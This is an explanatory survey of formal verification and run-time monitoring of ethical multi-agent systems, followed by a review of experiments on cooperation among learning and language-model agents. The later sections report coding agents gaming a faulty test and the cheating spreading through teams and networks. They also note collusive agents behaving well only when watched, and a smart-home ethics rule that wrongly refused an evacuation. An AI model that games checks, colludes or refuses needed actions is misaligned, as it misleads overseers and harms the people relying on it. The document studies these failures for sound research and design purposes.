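3. When both apply and some value satisfies both, the agent chooses such a value.

In the main example, agent C turns down a meeting date that agent A proposed and has to give A and B a reason. C has a rule against hurting anyone and a lower-priority rule against lying. There are four possible reasons. Saying that it has a date with A's wife, or that A is bad at organising meetings, would hurt A. Saying that it had an accident in a car B lent it would hurt B. Saying that it is sick would hurt nobody.

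| True reason | What C may tell A |
|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | Sick, or the car accident |
| Sick | Sick |
| A organises meetings badly | Sick, or the car accident |
| Car accident | Car accident |

A verified agent therefore lies to A only when the truth would hurt A. Mermet and Simon work out the results only for A, but the same conditions apply to B. If C has a date with A's wife, C must tell B about it, because this truth doesn't hurt B. A will then find out as soon as B mentions it. The proof covers each message separately and doesn't account for what the recipients might tell each other.

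The method keeps each proof manageable by generating many small statements to prove. It uses first-order logic, in which a search will eventually find a proof if one exists but may run forever if none does. A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the agent breaks the rule. The method also limits only one variable at a time, so it can't yet handle rules such as requiring a car on ice to drive more slowly the more sharply it turns.

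### A verified case: the robot and the hole

A model checker explores every state the system can reach and looks for one that violates a given property. Some checkers run the agent's real code. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), one called AJPF does this before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applies AJPF to the Bristol consequence engine, which simulates each possible action before the robot moves. In the engine's original experiments, the robot tried to keep other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It always saved a single "person", but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

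For the verification, the researchers rebuilt the scenario on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of the two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. The researchers then proved a weaker property for each person: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

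This result is less reassuring given the probabilities, which the researchers calculated with a second tool. Person 1 never falls in, but person 2 does about 72% of the time. The robot always begins by moving to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, which puts the hole between it and person 2. The robot then usually can't help person 2, but the property still holds because the property applies only when there is a safe path. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it cannot reject a harmless first move that rules out a rescue later.

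Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 sets of outcomes per action and 16⁴, or 65,536, combinations in all. They used AJPF to explore them all and prove that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put a person in the hole, it predicts the same of every other action. This result applies in any environment, but only to the engine's predictions, which may be wrong.

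The whole prototype took less than a week to build, but no running time is reported for the checks. The hospital-robot proof by Furbach and colleagues took under three seconds, and a second reasoning program needed about as long, but the hospital model had only four joint outcomes.

In *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017) object that checking the consequence engine covers only moments when the agent chooses between actions. Their method covers conditions that must hold throughout an agent's behaviour, such as a speed limit. They also propose using it to assess agents whose developers had no particular ethics in mind.

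### When every agent complies and nobody helps

Suppose a household on the street loses power, and every neighbour's agent follows the rule "help a household in an outage unless another agent is able to". The designer would like to infer the second of these properties from the first:

- **Individual property:** If there is an outage, an agent is able to help and no other agent is able to, then that agent helps.
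- **Group property:** If there is an outage and at least one agent is able to help, then at least one agent helps.

If only agent A can help, the rule requires it to, and both properties hold. But if A and B can both help, each is exempt because the other can. Both may then stand by without breaking the rule, so the individual property holds for each agent but the group property fails. The inference is wrong because an agent that can help won't necessarily do so.

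A designer can repair the rule by giving every agent its own number and changing the rule to "help if you are able to and no agent with a lower number is able to". Whenever any agents are able to help, the one with the lowest number among them has no exemption, so it must help. This proof works for any number of agents.

Changing "able to" to "already helping" would also be enough, because every able agent would then have a duty to help if nobody was helping. But A and B might both start at once and waste power. Numbering the agents avoids this, but B then has to know whether A is able to help. If A's battery has failed but its status still reads "able", B won't help. A should therefore have to confirm within, say, a minute, or the duty passes to B. The pool could also rotate the numbers so that the duty doesn't always fall first on the same household.

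When no agent can help alone, the repair sometimes has to change what the agents can do. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) describes two care robots and a man named Bob, whose medicine is in a stuck drawer. Opening the drawer takes both robots, but only one has the necessary action. The paper's logic can express what a group could achieve after a designer grants or removes an action. In a second example, the robots carry an oxygen tank that should stay out of the heat. Granting one robot the ability to turn right lets them reach Bob in a single step, and removing the other's "left" action until they arrive keeps them off the warm balcony. Checking whether a given change works is fast relative to the size of the model, but finding a change within a set size limit is NP-complete.

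### Why large groups are hard to check

The model can become too large to check exhaustively. If each battery agent can be in 10 states, four agents have 10,000 joint states and ten have 10 billion. A checker that explored a million states per second would need almost three hours to cover ten agents and about three million years to cover twenty. Mermet and Simon say this combinatorial explosion makes model checking very difficult in complex multi-agent systems.

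Checking ten agents separately would cover only 100 states, but it would miss the failure in the outage example, which occurs only when two agents can help at once. If all ten agents run the same program, the checker can ignore which agent is in which state and count only how many are in each, which reduces 10 billion joint states to 92,378. Treating the household with the medical device as a special case raises the number to 486,200, which is still manageable. A general proof, like the one for numbered agents, avoids counting states.

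### Open membership and run-time monitoring

Proofs also depend on assumptions about who belongs to the group. In the four-household pool, an agent that contributes only when at least two others do is sure of 1.2 units, enough for the medical device. If a fifth household joins and contributes nothing, three contributions still produce 4.8 units, but these are now split five ways. Each household gets 0.96 and the device stops, even though nobody has broken a rule or changed a program.

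The designer can make this guarantee independent of the pool's size. With *k* contributors among *n* members, each member gets 1.6*k*/*n*, which is at least 1 when *k* is at least 62.5% of *n*. An agent that contributes only when this condition holds is safe in a pool of any size, as long as the multiplier stays at 1.6 and the count is accurate. This proves what the agent can secure whatever the newcomers do, but not that they will contribute.

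A run-time monitor can check what the agents actually do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a system that checks language-model agents' messages against fixed conditions as they negotiate. The system does not prove that the conditions hold in every possible state, which makes it fast enough to use. A monitor for the battery pool could compare each promise with the meter reading and check that the payouts add up.

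The designer has to write properties whose violations a monitor can detect. A monitor can never report a violation of "somebody eventually helps", because help might still arrive. Adding a deadline, as in "somebody helps within five minutes", lets the monitor report a violation, but only after the household has waited five minutes.

Some monitors also correct actions before they take effect. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that changes an agent's planned action as little as possible while reducing violations. It adds up penalties for individual agents, pairs and the whole group. In the outage example, the individual penalties would be zero but the group penalty would not, so the filter could detect the problem. It would still have to choose whether A or B should help.

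The filter also allows compromises that a strict rule would not. It minimises the squared change to the action plus η times the penalty, where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an agent plans to contribute nothing but has a duty to contribute one unit, and can contribute any fraction *u* of it. The filter then minimises *u*² + η(1 − *u*). The agent contributes only half a unit when η = 1, and the whole unit only when η is at least 2. A hard limit is safer for a duty as important as powering the medical device.

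### Is finding the proof still the hard part?

For a long time, proofs took so much work to construct that there was good reason not to verify ordinary software. AI has changed this quickly. Leo de Moura (2026), the chief architect of the proof checker Lean, describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input.

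For a battery agent with a few dozen rules, finding proofs is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Deciding what to prove is harder. A compression library is correct if decompressing a file gives back the original, but there is no equally clear standard for a rule like "help a neighbour in need".

Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work in which a smart home has to respond to a fire at night. They wanted it to turn on the lights and evacuate the residents. They gave the residents' safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The system applied the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The residents needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights counted as a bad means to a good end, and the system rejected the evacuation.

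Each entry in that model looks sensible, and residents could easily have approved it. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on. The house could still have been proved to follow its theory, because the theory itself produced the refusal.

Testing scenarios can catch such errors. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) model-checked two other versions of the home agent, one utilitarian and one Kantian. They proved that if either agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house, however the circumstances change. When such a check fails, the model checker returns a counter-example, so a user who has just edited a rule can see which situation causes the failure. Another approach is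 an "ethical Turing test", which compares the machine's choice with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) attributes this test to Anderson and colleagues.

Even the fire property has gaps. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that waited an hour would satisfy the property. The property also depends on what the agent believes, so it doesn't cover a fire that the smoke detector misses. In their arbiter design, Dennis and Fisher suggest verifying the ethical rules separately from the components that interpret the situation. This makes the proof easier, but someone still has to test the smoke detector. Poorly specified checks may also reinforce flawed reasoning in language-model agents, according to *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

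### Diagnosing a failure

The table lists six failures that the operator of a battery pool should look for.

| Failure | Visible sign | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Agents wait for one another and nobody acts | Search the model for states that no agent can leave | Set a deadline and a default action |
| Norm conflict | An agent rejects every option or keeps switching between two | Ask a solver whether the agent can satisfy all its rules at once | Rank the rules or add an exception |
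| Misread situation | The reasoning is valid, but a meter contradicts one of the agent's beliefs | Feed the agent wrong, late and missing readings | Add a second source and a safe response to "unknown" |
| Outdated rules | Agents comply, but complaints and requests for exemptions increase | Rerun standard scenarios after any change in members, equipment or law | Revise the rules and verify them again |
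| Collusion that satisfies the rules | Members have perfect records while outsiders pay more | Measure the effect on outsiders, then see if it disappears when one member acts independently | Add a norm that protects outsiders, and audit joint plans |
| Diffused responsibility | Every agent reports that it complied, but the household has no power | Check the group property with several able agents | Assign the duty to one agent and name a backup |

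Deadlock and diffused responsibility look the same from outside, because in both cases nobody acts. The difference is visible in the agents' logs, where deadlocked agents are still waiting for a message or a move, while agents with diffused responsibility have each concluded that they have no duty. A deadline helps with deadlock but may not help with diffused responsibility, since an agent without a duty has no deadline to meet.

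The test for norm conflicts should include cases where an agent has already broken a rule, since these cases produce contradictions in standard deontic logic. Collusion is the hardest failure to detect, because agents may behave well only while somebody is watching, and cheating can spread from one agent to another.

Rules go out of date more quickly if agents learn them from their users. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such an agent could recheck itself against standard scenarios whenever its rules change and report any result that conflicts with ordinary ethics. *Formal Raising* (2026) similarly proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

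### Who is responsible for a joint outcome?

Dennis and Fisher's smart home identifies causes with a "but-for" test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. When A and B both stand by during the outage, the inaction of each counts as a cause of the harm because either agent could have restored the power.

When the household with the medical device contributes alone and loses power, the test gives a stranger answer, that none of the neighbours is a cause, because no single neighbour could have saved it. Under a looser test, an agent is a cause if its choice would have mattered had some of the others chosen differently. If one neighbour had contributed, a second neighbour's contribution would have brought the household to 1.2 units, so all three neighbours are causes. This seems closer to the truth.

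Being a cause is not the same as being at fault. A and B both contributed to the outage, but they did exactly what their rule allowed. Dennis and Fisher place the onus on the developer or deployer, because an explicit ethical agent cannot choose its own standards of right and wrong. In a group with several developers, an investigator can narrow this down by asking three things about each agent:

1. **Did it follow its rules?** If not, its developer should answer for the failure.
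2. **Were its beliefs true?** If not, responsibility may lie with whoever supplied the faulty sensor or the false report, and with a developer who relied on a single source.
3. **Did the rules secure the group property?** If not, whoever wrote or approved the pool's rules should answer for it, even if every agent complied.

More than one person may be responsible. If A's status was out of date and the rules didn't require A to confirm that it would help, both A's developer and the pool's rule-makers made a mistake. The investigator also needs a record of what each agent believed, which options it considered and which rule it applied. Dennis and Fisher cite Winfield and Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would let investigators reconstruct a decision from such a record.

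An investigation could take weeks, and the household should not have to wait that long for compensation. The pool could pay the household immediately from a common fund and recover the money later from whoever was at fault. If the fault lies in a rule that all four households adopted, the three that kept their power could share the cost equally. All four should agree on this before an outage, because afterwards each will have a reason to blame somebody else's agent.

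## What experiments show about moral agents and cooperation

Experiments are needed to find out whether a group of agents that follow ethical rules cooperates more than a group of selfish ones, because a proof that each agent follows its rules doesn't show this. Most researchers who have run such experiments used substitutes for a formal reasoner. Some gave learning agents a moral reward, a number that goes up when the agent acts ethically. Others gave language models a moral prompt, which describes an ethics in words that the model must interpret.

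### What a fair test needs

A fair test runs the same agents with and without the ethical component. Four selfish battery agents that play grim trigger will contribute to the pool every evening if they are patient enough, so full contribution is not evidence that agents are reasoning ethically. The underlying program also has to stay the same, because one language model may contribute three times as much as another under identical instructions.

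The group also has to include defectors. A group of four agents that always contribute fills the pool, and so does a group of four that contribute only if at least two others do. If free-riders replace two agents in each group, the two remaining unconditional contributors get 0.8 units each, while the two conditional contributors stop contributing and keep 1.0 each.

A single game can't show whether an agent acts on principle or out of habit. An agent that contributes every evening out of habit behaves just like a utilitarian until the pool develops the fault that returns only 0.9 units for each unit contributed. A test therefore needs several games, including some in which contributing is a mistake.

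It also needs a measure of fairness beside the total payoff. A common one is based on the Gini coefficient. For *n* agents with payoffs *r*,

equality = 1 − Σ|*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*| / (2*n* Σ*rᵢ*),

where the first sum covers every ordered pair of agents. With one free-rider in the battery pool, the total is 5.8 and equality is 1 − 6/(8 × 5.8), or about 0.87. If nobody contributes, equality is a perfect 1 but the total is only 4.0. Neither number is enough alone, and a pool with a medical device should report the lowest payoff as well.

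### Moral rewards for learning agents

The trials with moral rewards date from before 2025 and used small, simple learners. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had pairs of agents learn three games by playing them repeatedly. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; the volunteer's dilemma, where somebody has to bear a cost for everyone's benefit; and the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone.

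Some of their moral rewards depended on consequences and others on norms, and some agents had a single virtue while others combined several. In the battery pool, a utilitarian reward could be the group's total payoff. A deontological (duty-based) reward could subtract a penalty when the agent withholds after its neighbours have contributed.

A virtue-based reward could increase with equality. When one other agent contributes, equality is about 0.84 if the agent keeps its unit and 0.81 if it contributes. When two others contribute, keeping gives about 0.81 and contributing gives 0.87. Without being given the rule, the agent therefore learns the conditional duty described earlier, which is to contribute only if at least two others do. Four such agents would receive the same reward if none of them contributed as if all of them did.

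The researchers looked at whether the agents ended up cooperating, defecting or exploiting one another. A follow-up, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), mixed pro-social and anti-social learners in larger populations and found that certain types of moral agent could steer selfish agents towards cooperation. The type matters because, as the grim-trigger calculations showed, unconditional contributors can make cooperation among their selfish neighbours harder to sustain.

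*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) came closer to a formal reasoner. Its agents, called RAWL·E, learn explicit norms while applying the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle. In two simulated harvesting scenarios, societies of these agents had higher welfare, shared it more fairly and were more robust than societies of agents that learned without the principle. Their norms also helped the least advantaged members.

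This was a better test than most because it had a control group, two scenarios and a measure of fairness. But it compared whole societies, so it gives little evidence about how a Rawlsian agent would do among free-riders. In the battery pool, two maximin agents facing two free-riders would both keep contributing and get 0.8 each, although they would get 1.0 each if both stopped.

Researchers have since turned to language models, and some have fine-tuned them to make moral decisions. *CoopEval* argues that fine-tuning and moral prompts both depend on developers or users who want their agents to be ethical. Someone whose agent benefits from free-riding has no reason to use either method.

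### When judging others is costly

Moral prompts let researchers test several kinds of ethics without training anything. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used them to simulate moral evolution in a band of hunter-gatherers. The agents could gather plants safely or risk hunting, which could bring in more food and worked better in teams. They could also talk, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherited their parents' moral type.

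Each run began with two agents from each of four types. Universal agents cared about everyone, and reciprocal agents cared only about those who showed similar concern for others. Kin-focused agents cared about their families. Selfish agents had children but did not look after them. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had members at step 80. Several types could survive the same run.

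| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused families did best because they lived partly off the help of universal agents and put the surplus into children. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents did best because they shared with cooperators and shut out the rest. When agents' types were hidden, universal agents did best. Reciprocal agents then had to infer whom to trust from behaviour, and sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one. Universal agents helped everyone, so they didn't have to judge whom to trust, and others could not easily mistake them for selfish agents.

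Zhou and colleagues call this the cost of moral judgment. They argue that universal agents lead whenever judging others is hard, and cite the setting with less time to talk as a second example. But reciprocal agents survived there in three runs and universal agents in two, so only the four runs with hidden types support the claim. If hiding the types made no difference to universal agents, an improvement this large over the first setting would occur by chance about one time in seven.

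The idea is still plausible and can be quantified using the battery pool. Excluding a free-rider raises each contributor's payoff from 1.2 to 1.6. If checking the neighbours reduces each household's payoff by 0.1 units an evening, it is worthwhile only when there is a free-rider to exclude on more than a quarter of evenings. Wrongful exclusions raise that threshold.

### How far cooperation gets without ethics

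*CoopEval* provides the control condition that trials of moral agents often lack. It prompts six language models to each maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, first under the original rules and then under different mechanisms, which are changes to those rules.

With a mediator, players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. The plan might be to cooperate on behalf of everyone if all players delegate, and otherwise to defect on behalf of those who did. With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, and it takes effect only if everyone accepts it. The models wrote the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

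In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not tested |
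| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection removed the few cooperative models when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, but it mostly removed the models that failed to cooperate when there was repeated play, a mediator or a contract. One good contract proposal was often enough to support cooperation. In the three-player public goods game, which closely resembles the battery pool, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did.

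If four selfish battery agents can sign an enforceable contract, an ethical reasoner can add little further cooperation. But someone has to enforce the contract, and the agents must be able to compensate one another with something they all value. The mechanisms would also work for a cartel, and *CoopEval* warns that they could support collusion. A contract also wouldn't protect the medical device unless a household thought to propose it.

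### Cooperation out of habit

Models can also appear cooperative for reasons unrelated to ethics or incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, the disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

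An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 40(1 − *p*). At a 10% risk that average is 36, so the group does better by contributing nothing. At 90% it is 4, so the group does better by meeting the target. Both choices give the same average at a risk of 50%.

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and the money could not help anyone. By contrast, when people played under these rules in an earlier experiment, half of the groups filled the pool at 90% risk, but none did at 10%.

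The prompt described the pool as a climate account and stated that the group must reach the target, so its wording was somewhat moral. Replacing these words with neutral ones made little difference at zero risk. Adding a statement that only the player's own cash payoff mattered had a larger effect, though not always a sensible one. The table shows average contributions, with the group's best choice in the last row.

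| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything, so the third column doesn't prove a mistake, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which of two strategies paid more on average. Three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount.

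The battery agent with a fixed duty behaves this way when it keeps contributing to a faulty pool. In a trial run only at 90% risk, most of these models would have seemed concerned for the group.

### Why a moral prompt helped in one game and reasoning hurt in another

Two well-known results seem to conflict. In one, asking "what if everybody did that?" made language models more cooperative. In the other, models designed to reason at length before answering became free-riders. If moral thinking is a kind of reasoning, it is odd that more reasoning helped cooperation in one game and hurt it in the other.

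*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a limited resource. In its main scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake lasts and each has 120 tons after a year. Agents running on the weakest models emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each. Those running on the best model, GPT-4o, sustained the shared resource for the full year in 53% of runs across three scenarios.

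Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock began to shrink. On average, this universalisation prompt lengthened survival by four months and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units. The models they tested are now old, and current ones would probably need less help.

However, the prompt both raised the moral question and supplied the answer to a calculation that many of the models got wrong. A better control would have given other agents the same number without mentioning what everyone else might do. The three scenarios, about fish, pasture and pollution, also share the same mathematics, so they amount to a single game.

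The second result comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used no moral prompt. Seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 1.6, as in the battery pool. In every round, agents chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. They couldn't talk, and the game reshuffled their labels each round, so no agent could build a reputation.

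Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people did in a similar experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of its choices counted as free-riding. Its explanations often cited its own payoff and the lack of any way to enforce cooperation.

The two games reward different kinds of thinking, and the fishing game in GovSim rewards foresight. Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10. The lake recovers only to 80 tons, and if everyone then keeps it at that level, each can take 8 tons a month. The greedy fisher ends the year with 20 + 11 × 8 = 108 tons, when taking 10 tons every month would have given it 120. Even a selfish agent does better by limiting its catch if it looks far enough ahead, which means that many of the failures in GovSim were failures of foresight. In support of this,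 models that chose sustainable catches when tested alone also kept the lake stocked for longer.

In the public goods game, a token given to a group of seven returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the giver. An agent that calculates its own advantage correctly will keep the token unless it expects to be punished for keeping it or rewarded for giving it. Better reasoning therefore helps cooperation when selfishness is shortsighted, but can reduce it when selfishness benefits the agent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not try the universalising question in this game. It might have helped here too, because each agent gets 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperates fully and only 40 if everyone free-rides.

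The paper's title also attributes more harm to reasoning than the data can show. The average contribution of o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest, though the last figure comes from a single run. Its payoff fell across the same settings, from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0. The final payoff is lower than the 40 tokens each agent would have received if nobody had contributed, partly because the agents spent so much on punishing one another.

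Reasoning models differ in how selfishly they behave. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), 225 agents chose where to live in a simulated city. A slightly crowded district suited a resident better than a slightly empty one, so a move that helped one resident could make the city worse off. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first by default, but became more altruistic when they could read a public message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which also reason before answering, put the city first even when this left them worse off. In *CoopEval*, recent models defected when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, whether or not they reasoned. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether the model reasons.

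### Whether good conduct survives bad company

Piatti and colleagues did not test the universalising agents in GovSim against a determined free-rider. They ran that test with ordinary GPT-4o agents, which had not received the universalising prompt. Four of these agents had three months to establish a norm before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 94% to 72%. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

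An agent can also harm its group without being told to be selfish. In the disaster game, Qwen3-235B tended to contribute its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly their share, so there was nothing extra to cover the shortfall. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents contributed slightly more than they needed to and could absorb it.

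Huynh and colleagues also simulated what happens when agents copy whoever earns more. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, because an agent that contributes less than its neighbours always earns more than they do. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The smaller population resembles four households that replace their battery agents with whichever agent earns most on their street.

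*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of how misbehaving agents influence others, with 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write code for a problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed. Each agent's prompt told it not to tailor its code to the tests and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task honestly.

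Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams whose shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, the exception among the models, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

Vaid then changed the label on the cheat but not the code. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the results cheated. The label seems to work as permission, but the code also shows the next agent how to cheat, even after a rejection.

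Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated. The figure was 82% when the same warning came after the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

Cheating also spread from a single planted cheater through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

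Cheating did not always carry over to the next problem. On a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty shared record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. This suggests that wiping the shared record between tasks could help more than correcting its labels.

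All of these tasks involved code with a faulty test, and an agent that copies a coding trick might not copy a neighbour that withholds power. Still, the study is a serious warning for any design that relies on norms written in a prompt. The agents had read a clear rule, but most of the models followed it much less often once a colleague had broken it successfully.

### What carries over to formal reasoners

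The smart-grid and asset-market trials described earlier used formal reasoners, but neither compared how much agents cooperated when the reasoners were present and when they were absent. The evidence on cooperation comes from trials that used substitutes for formal reasoners. This table shows which requirements for a fair test were met by each trial that used an ethical component.

| Trial | Ethical component | Compared with agents without it | Included defectors | Games |
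|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | Moral reward | Yes | Yes | Three |
| RAWL·E | Principle and learned norms | Yes | No, compared whole societies | Two harvesting scenarios |
| GovSim universalisation | Moral prompt | Yes | No | One game in three versions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Moral prompt | Only with selfish agents | Yes | One world, four settings |
| Vaid | Rule in the prompt | No, every agent had the rule | Yes | One kind of task |

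Some of these findings should apply to a formal reasoner. The harm from moral judgment comes from missing information, so a formal reasoner will face it too. If it can't see why a neighbour withheld its unit, it will make the same mistake as a reciprocal hunter-gatherer that misreads a stranger. Cooperation through contracts should also carry over, since it relies on self-interest rather than ethics.

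A formal reasoner might avoid the gap that Huynh and colleagues found between what models answered and what they did. If the battery accepts commands only from the reasoner, the reasoner's conclusion determines what the battery does. A reasoner could also answer the universalising question without help, provided its designer gave it a correct model of the lake or the pool.

An arbiter that forbids an action will still forbid it after a neighbour gets away with it, so it should help stop cheating from spreading. But the arbiter has to recognise the forbidden action, which can be difficult. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged as cheating were honest. After Vaid revised the detector, almost all of its flags were correct.

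A conditional rule can also spread defection when every agent follows it correctly. If one of the four battery agents stops contributing, the other three each still count two other contributors and carry on. If a second stops, the remaining two each count only one, so they stop as well. A meter that wrongly reports a second defector could have the same effect. From outside, the result would look like the contagion in Vaid's networks.

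### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet published the direct comparison that would settle how much a formal reasoner adds, at least among the work discussed here. It would use one language model as the planner in every battery and run it under four conditions:

1. The model has no ethical instructions.
2. The model has the pool's rules in its prompt.
3. An external reasoner applies the same rules to the model's proposals.
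4. An external program sends back proposals at random and asks the model to think again.

The last condition is needed because any veto makes the model reason again, which might change its behaviour even if the rules have no effect. Each condition should run with and without a fine for withholding, since the fine alone may produce as much cooperation as is possible. Groups should contain zero, one or two defectors. The games should include the ordinary pool, the faulty pool, a shared resource like the lake, and a choice between a good norm and a bad one.

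The researchers would have to count groups rather than agents, because four agents that react to one another don't produce four independent results. About 90 groups per condition would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of successful groups from 50% to 70%. The full design has 96 combinations, so it needs 8,640 groups, or 34,560 agents, which is less than twice as many as Vaid used.

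For each group, researchers should report the total payoff, equality, the lowest payoff and the number of broken rules. They should also count how often an agent refuses to do something harmless, because a reasoner that blocks everything would never break a prohibition. They should look especially closely at the faulty pool, where an agent that has learned to look cooperative will keep contributing, while a reasoner that has the right principle and reads the fault correctly should stop.

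## Testing whether the group becomes more intelligent

All four battery agents can contribute every evening and still plan the week badly. To find out whether a formal ethical reasoner makes the group more capable as well as more cooperative, a tester has to decide what to measure and what to compare the result with.

### Three measures of group ability

The most direct measure is success on a joint task. The four agents could plan a week's charging together while the tester counts the nights on which a household runs short. The tester can also measure the accuracy of the group's judgments by asking questions with checkable answers, such as whether a household's backup battery is empty. A more ambitious measure is a general group factor, a single score that should predict how well a group will do on tasks it has never tried.

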